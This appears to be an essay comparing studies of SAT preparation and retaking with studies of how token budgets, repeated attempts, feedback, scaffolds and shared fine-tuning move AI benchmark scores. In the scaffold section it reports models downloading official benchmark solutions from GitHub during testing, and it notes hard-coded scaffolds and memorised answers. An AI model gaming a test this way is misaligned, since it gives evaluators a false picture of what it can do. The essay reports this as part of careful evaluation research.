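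The two policies disagreed about 13.4% of applicants, not far from the 7% to 10% whose decision depended on preparation in the previous section's example. Both policies fill the same number of places, so half of those applicants, or 6.7% of the pool, got in only when the school used the GRE. The whole class is 20% of the pool, so about a third of the places went to different people under the two policies. The average barely moved because most of these people were near the cutoff and had similar prospects. The school therefore has little reason to care which of them it admits, even though the decision matters to the applicants.

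The GRE mattered even less when Gaebler and colleagues used language models to extract 396 measures from transcripts, recommendations, essays and résumés. With this information, the two policies led to different decisions for 9.5% of applicants, and using the GRE raised the class average by only 0.03. Both policies admitted nearly the same mix of students by undergraduate college rank, race and nationality, so the GRE did not help find many more talented applicants from lesser-known colleges. The researchers caution that the SAT may be more informative for undergraduate admissions, where many applicants have nearly perfect grades. Admissions officers working without a statistical model may also find it harder to do without test scores.

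### Retaking the SAT

The GRE study added or removed a score that applicants already had. A college or government could instead help students earn better scores through targeted investment, which means paying for preparation for the candidates whose scores probably understate their ability. The simplest kind is a second attempt at the test.

Only 54% of students who take the SAT take it again. In *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2019) estimated how a second attempt affects students' scores and college choices. They compared students who scored just below a round number with students who scored at or just above it. Someone who scores 1490 is a little more likely to retake the test than someone who scores 1500, but the two are otherwise nearly identical. Comparing all students who retake the test with all those who do not would be misleading,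 because the retakers may be more ambitious.

The study's main sample was 12 million students from the high school classes of 2006 to 2014, when the maximum SAT score was 2400. Scoring just below a multiple of 100 raised the chance of retaking the test by one percentage point on average, and by 12 percentage points at the highest threshold. The researchers divided the resulting difference in college enrolment by the difference in retaking, which gives the effect of a second attempt on students who made one because they had just missed a round number.

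On average, second scores were 46 points higher than first scores. But most colleges combine a student's best result in each section, and by that measure the gain was 90 points, equivalent to about 60 on today's 1600-point scale. So roughly half of that gain comes from a better second performance. The rest comes from ignoring the worse result in each section, which helps even a student who has learned nothing between tests. Students whose first scores were in the lower half gained 120 points.

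Retaking the test raised the chance of enrolling at a four-year college by 13 percentage points, and by 30 points for low-income students. Many of these students would otherwise have gone to two-year colleges. They had not changed where they applied, so the most likely explanation is that higher scores got them in. Enrolment at the most selective colleges did not change.

Low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely than high-income students to retake the SAT. If they retook it at the same rate, their enrolment at four-year colleges would rise by about 6 points (0.21 × 0.30), a quarter of the enrolment gap between low- and high-income SAT takers. Among all high school graduates, many of whom never take an entrance test, equal retake rates would close at most 10% of the enrolment gap.

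Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are large. Students who retake a test because they narrowly missed a round number may be unusually determined to attend a four-year college, so the effect on other students may be smaller. The calculation also assumes that colleges would not respond. If every low-income student gained 90 points, a college with a fixed number of places would have to turn away someone else or raise its standards.

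Timing accounts for part of the difference in retaking. Students who first take the SAT in their final year of high school have little time to retake it. More than 40% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students first take it that late, compared with just over 20% of white and Asian students. For each month earlier that students first take the test, their chance of retaking it is more than four percentage points higher. Some of that association probably arises because better organised students both start earlier and retake more often, but moving the first test earlier would cost very little.

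### Testing everyone

Allowing retakes doesn't help students who never take the test. Several American states now require all public high school students to take the ACT or SAT, and the states pay the fee. Joshua Hyman studied this policy in *ACT for All* (2016). Garg and colleagues quote his finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would score that well but take neither test, so by his estimate a third of college-ready poor students had no score to send.

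Hyman found that compulsory testing slightly raised enrolment at four-year colleges, mostly among students who probably would not have taken a test otherwise and those at the poorest high schools. This effect is much smaller than the 13 points for retaking, but the two figures describe different groups. Hyman's figure is an average over all students, most of whom would have taken a test anyway or were not going to attend a four-year college. The retaking figure covers only students who retook the test because of a near miss.

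David Card and Laura Giuliano found something similar among much younger children in *Universal Screening Increases the Representation of Low-Income and Minority Students in Gifted Education* (2016). A large Florida school district had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programmes. It then gave every second-grader a short screening test, but kept the same standard for admission. The share of poor, Black and Hispanic children in the programmes rose substantially, because parents and teachers had overlooked many who qualified.

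Both policies changed decisions by producing scores for people who had none, and neither depended on improving anyone's performance. Retaking a test, by contrast, raises an existing score. Compulsory college tests may also work partly by encouraging students to consider applying, which is a separate effect from informing admissions officers.

In 2024, while reviewing its test-optional policy, Dartmouth found that some less advantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. Friedman and colleagues cite later work by Sacerdote and colleagues with similar results. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, though, students who had not sent a score earned the same first-year grades, on average, as students with scores just below 1300. An admissions officer who knows this has good reason to treat a missing score as a mediocre one.

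That assumption hurts a student with a 1400 from a high school where the average is 1100, who may not realise that Dartmouth would count the score as high. Either telling applicants how officers read their scores or requiring everyone to submit scores would fix much of this problem without extra preparation.

### What a college loses by dropping the test

Garg and colleagues used the records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997 to put realistic numbers on the trade-off between the information a test gives and the applicants it shuts out. They used college grades after the first year as a proxy for ability, divided the students by how privileged their high schools were, and then estimated the amount of error in each part of an application.

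For students from privileged schools, the standard deviation (SD) of the error was 2.00 for class rank and 3.30 for test scores, both converted to the scale of college grades. For the other students, it was 2.65 and 3.11. Class rank was more accurate than the test for both groups. Compared with students from privileged schools, the others had noticeably less accurate class ranks and slightly more accurate test scores. The model weights each measure by one divided by the square of this SD. Based on these weights, adding the test to class rank increases the information about students from privileged schools by 37% and about the others by 73%.

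The researchers then simulated a college with 1,000 places and 10,000 applicants, half from each group. All the privileged applicants had taken the test, but only 40% of the others had, a figure based on SAT participation in California. In one version, the 40% were chosen at random. In the other, students decided whether the test was worth taking, so those with the best chance of admission took it. The researchers also tried replacing class rank with first-year college grades, which predict later grades much more accurately.

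| Other information | Who takes the test in the less privileged group | Average grade of class, with test | Average grade, without test | Less privileged share, with test | Less privileged share, without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| Class rank | Most promising 40% | 3.42 | 3.33 | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| First-year grades | Random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29.4% | 52.4% |
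| First-year grades | Most promising 40% | 3.76 | 3.74 | 52.5% | 52.4% |

In one version the test-takers are a random 40%, and in the other they are the most promising 40%. If the college has only class rank to judge applicants by, dropping the test lowers the quality of the class in both versions, but it helps less privileged students in the random version and hurts them in the other. If the college has first-year grades, it gains from dropping the test in the random version and loses almost nothing in the other.

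The results therefore depend heavily on who skips the test. If only weak students skipped it, nearly all college-ready poor students would have scores. Hyman's estimate that a third of them have none suggests that the real pattern is somewhere between the two versions. The simulation cannot show who skips the test, because more than 99.9% of the real Texas applicants had scores and the researchers had to invent the missing ones. They present the results as examples of what can happen and do not recommend a policy. They note that a state can avoid much of the trade-off by paying for the test and giving it to everyone at convenient times.

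### Who should get the help

A college that thinks its test underrates one group can lower the bar for that group or find out more about its members. Reich argues for the second approach, under the name affirmative information. The argument starts from a theorem about two groups with different average outcomes. When predictions are imperfect, qualified members of the group with the lower average can have as good a chance of acceptance as qualified members of the other only if their group makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people qualified, or if decisions about their group are more accurate.

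Reich then simulated how a lender would respond to each approach, using the household finance data from the previous section. When the lender had to accept lower scores from less educated applicants, it raised its cutoffs overall to offset the extra defaults. Reliable payers in that group gained only modestly, and those in the more educated group lost. When the lender instead had more information about the less educated group, that group's reliable payers usually did better than when it accepted lower scores, and the more educated group was hardly affected.

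Universal testing and gifted screening support this argument, since both found qualified people without lowering a standard. The policy master's degree is less encouraging, because adding a test score to the transcripts, essays and recommendations applicants had already supplied barely changed the quality or background of the admitted class. Extra information seems most useful when the decision-maker has very little. It does not help a student whose low score correctly reflects bad schooling, because that student needs teaching, which costs far more than a test.

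In *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ask which students should get preparation when there is not enough for everyone. They studied New York City's eight specialized high schools, which admit students only by their scores on an entrance test. About 29,000 students took the test for 2016–17, and about 5,000 got a place. Half of the students admitted come from 5% of the city's middle schools.

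Students whom the city classifies as disadvantaged scored lower, but the distribution of their scores closely matched everyone else's after the researchers divided each score by 0.88. The researchers assume that the two groups are equally able and attribute the whole 12% reduction to poor preparation. In their main model, they also assume that a tutoring voucher restores the whole loss. They measure the harm to each student by how far the loss pushes the student down the ranking of schools.

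The harm is greatest for students in the middle of the range, where scores are so crowded together that a small drop lets many other students overtake them. The very best students have fewer rivals with similar scores and get into a good school anyway. Faenza and colleagues therefore recommend giving most of the help to average performers, whereas scholarships usually go to top performers.

"Average" is slightly misleading here, because the researchers left out everyone too weak to win a place. With enough vouchers for 10% of the remaining disadvantaged students, the best recipients were those who would score between 527 and 543 with full preparation. Without help, these students would get 0.88 times those scores, or about 464 to 478. The researchers put the admission cutoff at about 475, so the vouchers would go to students whose lost points leave them close to it. Preparation also changed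 the decision for students near the cutoff in the previous section's example.

The retaking study fits this advice fairly well. Students with low first scores gained more than students with high ones, and the extra points moved people from two-year to four-year colleges without affecting enrolment at the most selective colleges. But the students gained 90 points out of 2400, far too little to reverse a 12% loss. The Ivy-Plus results fit less well with the assumption that the whole gap is a loss on the test. If it were, disadvantaged students should have earned clearly better college grades than others with the same scores, and they did not. Those were different students taking a different test, but it seems more likely that much of the loss comes from schooling. If so, a voucher would have to pay for a good deal of teaching, not just a few weeks of practice papers.

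Giving vouchers only to students in a narrow range of scores also encourages cheating. A student just above the range could do badly on purpose to get a voucher, and a student who doesn't may lose a place to someone who got one. Faenza and colleagues suggest a lottery in which the students whom the loss harms most have the best odds. They show that, in their model, this removes the incentive to underperform if there are not too many vouchers. If the planner doesn't know how ability is distributed, however, a rule is certain to remove the incentive only if it gives higher scorers at least as good a chance as lower scorers, so it can't favor students in the middle over those above them.

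Choosing who gets help matters much less when the help is cheap. A second attempt at the SAT cost $40 to $60 in the years that Goodman and colleagues studied, and a state that pays for everyone's test does not need to guess who is underrated. Tutoring is expensive enough that it has to be rationed, and directing it to students near the cutoff works best where a fixed cutoff exists, as at New York's specialized high schools. Dartmouth has no fixed cutoff, so it could not tell a tutor which students are 20 points short.

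## How token budgets, repeated attempts and scaffolds move an AI system's score

AI testers can measure the effect of a token budget or scaffold directly by testing the same model with a small budget and a large one, or in two different scaffolds. Nothing carries over from the first test to the second. Researchers who want to know how much preparation raises an SAT score have to look for natural experiments, such as students who retake the test because they just missed a round number.

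### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues did this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. They used five benchmarks: FrontierMath, HealthBench, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects). They also reanalysed earlier results, from a partly different set of models, on the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag exercises and The Last Ones, its simulated network attack.

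In the main experiment, every model worked in the same simple scaffold. When the record of a model's work grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary so that the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers to one task, though a second model ended the run if several answers in a row meant the same thing. Each model made ten runs at each task. In five runs, it was told after every submission whether the answer was right, and the run ended with the first correct answer. In the other five, it received the same neutral message after every submission and had to judge whether its answer needed more work.

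The results take the form of a cumulative success curve, which shows the score at every budget up to the limit. For run i, let sᵢ be the best score of any answer in the run, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. With a budget of t tokens, the run's score is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose a model makes ten runs and solves the task in three of them, after 400,000, 800,000 and 6 million tokens. Its curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens and at 30% for 10 million. Calculating the curve from one set of runs saves testers from repeating the experiment at every budget, but it assumes that a model with few tokens would work the same way as one with many. A model with information about its remaining budget might submit something sooner when few tokens are left.

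The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations typically allow and the limit in this experiment.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Limit in the experiment (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
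| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of error of more than 10 points for the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers measured the gain from the top of the typical range, which makes the gain look small. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from ten minutes to more than three hours. A model uses 7.3 million tokens in the longest tasks, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks stop long before that many tokens are used.

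In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), where the researchers work, reports a much larger gain. Scores on the two software benchmarks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The two results are compatible because models gain a lot between 1 million tokens and the most generous published budgets, and very little beyond them. A tester who already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't need to raise the budget, but one who allows half a million would see much higher scores with a larger one.

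Readers often cannot tell which kind of tester produced a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including AI companies' own reports. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit, and 28 did not report how many answers the model could submit.

The shape of the curve at the limit shows whether an even larger budget might help. McFadyen and colleagues measure it with

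growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million is still gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The researchers treat anything below 1 point as a sign that the curve is flattening. By this measure, all ten models in the capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six in TerminalBench at 10 million, so their scores are only lower bounds.

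On HealthBench, by contrast, the scores of all six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model answering a medical question can't test its answer on a patient. McFadyen and colleagues add that a different scaffold or marking method might still produce gains on HealthBench.

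The evidence is a little mixed on whether more tokens keep raising scores on simulated network attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau among seven models released up to February 2026, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding roughly the same amount to their scores. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on The Last Ones, which run to April 2026, two of the five models did level off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it had got as far as it could, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack.

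### Why a small budget ends the longest tasks first

A model that runs out of tokens tends to fail long tasks, whereas a student who runs out of time on the SAT loses whichever questions come last. For 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag exercises, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. The number of tokens rose with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long requires about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore leaves short tasks unaffected and cuts off long ones, including some that the model could have solved with more tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

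A larger token budget can lengthen a model's estimated time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given probability. AISI uses a probability of 80% for its cyber exercises. It estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours for the most advanced models with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

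In both cases, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon only six or seven times as long. If the models had failed only because they ran out of tokens, the horizon should have become at least 20 times as long, given the relationship between tokens and human time. So they must also fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as an undetected mistake partway through.

The 14-hour estimate is also less reliable than the 2-hour one because it extends the fitted curve beyond any exercise the models attempted. According to AISI, the longest exercise in the suite takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest exercises even with 2.5 million tokens. To measure models like these, AISI needs longer tasks at least as much as larger budgets.

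The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

The trend steepens because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones do. If an evaluator measures how much a small budget lowered the scores of last year's models on average and adds that amount to this year's scores, the correction will therefore be too small.

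### More than one answer

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each task, whereas most published evaluations that state a rule on this accept only one. The next table shows how much the success rate rose between a model's first answer and its best one, with and without feedback. The last column shows the effect of dividing a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one.

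| Benchmark | More answers, no feedback (points) | More answers, with feedback (points) | Ten short attempts instead of one long one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Larger token budgets barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but allowing more submissions raised them a lot. Nearly all of this improvement came in the first three or four submissions. A test that accepts only one answer won't show it, regardless of the token budget.

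These gains should be interpreted with care because the researchers counted the best answer in each run, even when the model had not identified it as the best. Colleges do something similar when they combine a student's highest SAT section scores. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer from each run, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would not get the full benefit of the extra attempts, though a small trial suggested that another model could often pick out the better answer.

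An older model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the HealthBench answers, and McFadyen and colleagues compared some of its marks with those of two stronger models. Where the stronger models agreed with each other, GPT-4o-mini's mark was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of a simple average, but taking the best of ten attempts tends to select answers that the marker overrated. Some of the 28-point gain is therefore probably due to marking errors. This is not a concern on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

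Short attempts are useful only if each has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts beat one once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, one long attempt was better until the budget reached at least 23 million tokens.

### Feedback and other kinds of help

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly tripled the gain from extra attempts. Suppose a question asks for the year of an obscure treaty. The model answers 1742, is told that this is wrong, tries 1745 and then 1748, and is right on the third attempt. It could narrow the answer down to a few years, but it needed the feedback to find the right one. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from this benchmark because a model could have guessed the answers. Questions with only a few plausible answers have a milder form of the same problem.

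In other kinds of work, people get feedback from the work itself. An attacker who tries to break into a computer can usually see whether the attempt worked, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a program that checks it. Telling a model whether it has found the right flag in a hacking test therefore gives it little information that a real attacker wouldn't have. But if only a long laboratory experiment could show whether an answer was right, instant feedback during a test would overstate how much the model could help someone in practice.

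So an evaluator should provide the feedback that the people it worries about would have. Feedback may matter less than expected on several benchmarks. It made no statistically detectable difference to whether models eventually succeeded on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. On TerminalBench, it mainly reduced the number of submissions needed. Models with feedback achieved 90% of the gain from extra answers within five submissions, while those without it needed 14.

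Tools can also help in less legitimate ways. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from public software projects. In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub, where the projects keep their code, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

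A scaffold can even solve the problem itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models then took four tests of how well they could track what people in a story know, believe and want. GPT-5.4-mini answered 49% of the questions correctly without a scaffold, 76% on average across all the scaffolds, and 91% with the best one.

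However, more than half of the scaffolds contained ordinary code that worked out some answers by fixed rules. Answers on BigToM, one of the tests, depend largely on whether a character saw something change, and the scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 got every question right. That score mostly measures GPT-5.5's programming skill rather than whether GPT-5.4-mini understands people.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can also use a clever scaffold, so evaluators cannot ignore scores obtained with one. They need to know how much the model contributes, and could find out by running a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the danger comes mostly from the scaffold, and safeguards on the stronger model would not achieve much.

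### How much the scaffold matters

Studies of scaffolds appear to disagree. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, along with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

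- ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.
- Planner-actor-rater divides the work into three roles, so that the model plans, carries out the steps and reviews its progress separately.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan before it touches any tools.

The largest difference was for Opus on the 86 harder questions. It answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions varied by only 6 points.

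The 28-point gap depends on how interrupted runs are counted as well as on the scaffold. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software could not read, which stopped nearly a fifth of Opus's harder runs in planner-actor-rater. The gap excludes those runs and falls to 14 points if they count as failures. Counting them penalises the scaffold for errors it did not cause, but excluding them may favour it, because the errors came from a tool that fetches web pages and may have removed more of the questions that depended on the web.

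The scaffolds also came with different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about as much from planner-then-executor as from planner-actor-rater, which suggests that the tools may explain much of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning to save money, which may have made scaffolds that require planning more useful to them.

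In February 2026, METR compared its usual scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Users had wondered whether METR was underrating models by testing them in simpler software. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before the model takes one.

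Neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR points out that people normally supervise these products as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond, and Opus in Claude Code sometimes submitted a poor solution because it had reached the end of its plan.

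I think the two studies conflict less than they appear to. METR compared scaffolds that already suited their models, and its preliminary results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The tools in Starace's ReAct scaffold may have suited Opus badly. Replacing a bad scaffold can raise a score a lot, but switching between good ones usually does not.

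Liu and Han's experiment supports this. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. They also repeated many runs with the same scaffold, which most earlier studies had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

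Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point gap only about half the time. They therefore ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, where they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

The exceptions were particular pairs of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When one of its replies hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not, and nearly all of the runs that ended with a cut-off reply failed. Under METR's old guidelines, most of these failures would count as spurious. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, so OpenCode was not a bad scaffold in general.

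Faults of this kind may explain some of the larger differences in earlier work. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the 29.4 points for the choice of model. But Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that study, used with the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

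The scaffold also matters less if testers count a model's best attempt. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares three scaffold settings on 36 long tasks in AI research and development. A model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between settings, while its average score varied by up to 0.055, the figure for Kimi K2.7 Code. The scaffolds mostly affected how consistently a model succeeded, and all three settings ranked the models in the same order.

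### Whether stronger models need less elicitation

Older models depended much more on their scaffolds. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. It solved about 33% of the tasks in a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, which they called low elicitation. The best public result with the same model, which they called high elicitation, was 62.2%. The best scaffolds typically used more computing and included instructions written for this benchmark, so the 29-point difference is not due to the software alone.

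Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, lists a score of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with the very simple mini-SWE-agent. A model of the same generation scored 77.6% with a more elaborate scaffold. The simple scaffold's result was far above the low-elicitation forecast, and most of the gap between low and high elicitation had disappeared.

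The same may be happening with prompts. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) gave models grade-school word problems with a strict set of rules, including one against using outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 with a plain request to think step by step. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 did slightly worse with the rules, at 94.0% against 96.4%, because it took the wording too literally. Khan ran each test only once, and GPT-4o's four-problem difference could easily be luck. GPT-5's difference of about 31 problems is less likely to be.

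Repeated attempts show a similar pattern. On all five of McFadyen and colleagues' main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from ten short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Newer models gain more from a large token budget, which is why AISI's trend became steeper. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but later rejected that prediction. On the harder GAIA questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models.

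Part of the explanation may be that a prompt to think step by step, or a scaffold that requires a plan, supplies a habit that weaker models lack and stronger ones already have. Extra tokens instead let a model make more use of the habits it has, which helps more if the model can notice and repair its own mistakes.

Difficulty matters as well. With the faulty runs left out, Starace's gaps between the best and worst scaffold were as follows.

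| Model | Easier questions (points) | Harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrinks steadily as the models get stronger, as Starace had predicted, but on the harder ones it does not shrink. If this holds more widely, a stronger model needs less elicitation only for tasks that have become easy for it. Tests for dangerous abilities mostly use tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where good elicitation would still matter. But Opus 5.5 did equally well in all three scaffolds on Liu and Han's hardest coding tasks, so difficulty alone cannot explain how much elicitation a model needs. Developers have worked hard to make models good at coding, which may have built in much of what coding scaffolds used to add.

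Comparisons in points can also mislead, because a model that already scores well has less room to improve. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, scaffolds from the same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 75% and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash from 76% to 87%. The weaker model gained more than twice as many points, but the scaffolds eliminated similar shares of the two models' errors, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. The narrow range of scores for recent models on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect this lack of room.

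Finally, a small gap may mean that nobody has tried very hard. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high, a much smaller difference than on SWE-bench Verified. They thought the "high" figure was probably not very high, because far fewer people had worked on getting good scores on Cybench, and they did not conclude that scaffolds matter less in cybersecurity. Every gap in these studies is a difference between two scores that somebody has obtained, so none of them includes the gain from a better scaffold that nobody has built yet.

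## Giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test

Testers choose the scaffold and the token budget, but some of a model's preparation comes from its own training. One developer may train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions while another uses almost none. The first model will then do better on a multiple-choice test even if the two are equally able. AI researchers can fine-tune every model on the same examples before the test, which is close to giving every college applicant the same SAT preparation course, something a college can't do.

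### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as training that draws on knowledge of what a benchmark asks for, without using the test questions. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 added instruction data (requests paired with good responses) to the model's initial training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by checking which mixes raised benchmark scores.

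Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this cheating and doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained in the mountains were better prepared for the thin air, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train there.

Fine-tuning every model on similar problems would not remove the advantage of a model that had memorised the answers to the actual questions. *VeRA* (2026) changed the inputs to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition but kept the same computation, and 16 models scored an average of 14 points lower on the changed versions. The drop was about half as large for the 2025 competition, which the models had had less time to encounter.

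### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not fine-tuned. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, around the time when developers began to mention training on the test task in their technical reports. They then fitted the equation

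accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and C is the amount of computing used in initial training. Models below the computing level c only guess, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computing.

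Next, they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and separately on about 600,000 math problems. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, because older models' scores often rose from chance level to well above it while newer models gained comparatively little.

To check that training on the test task could produce such a lead, the researchers created one using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model and compared the copies with the originals. Then they fine-tuned both groups.

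| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead before equal fine-tuning (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models over the originals | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned older models over the originals | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The artificial lead was about as large as the real one, and giving every model the same fine-tuning removed it. Training on the test task is therefore a convincing explanation for most of the real lead, though this result can't show what the newer models' developers did.

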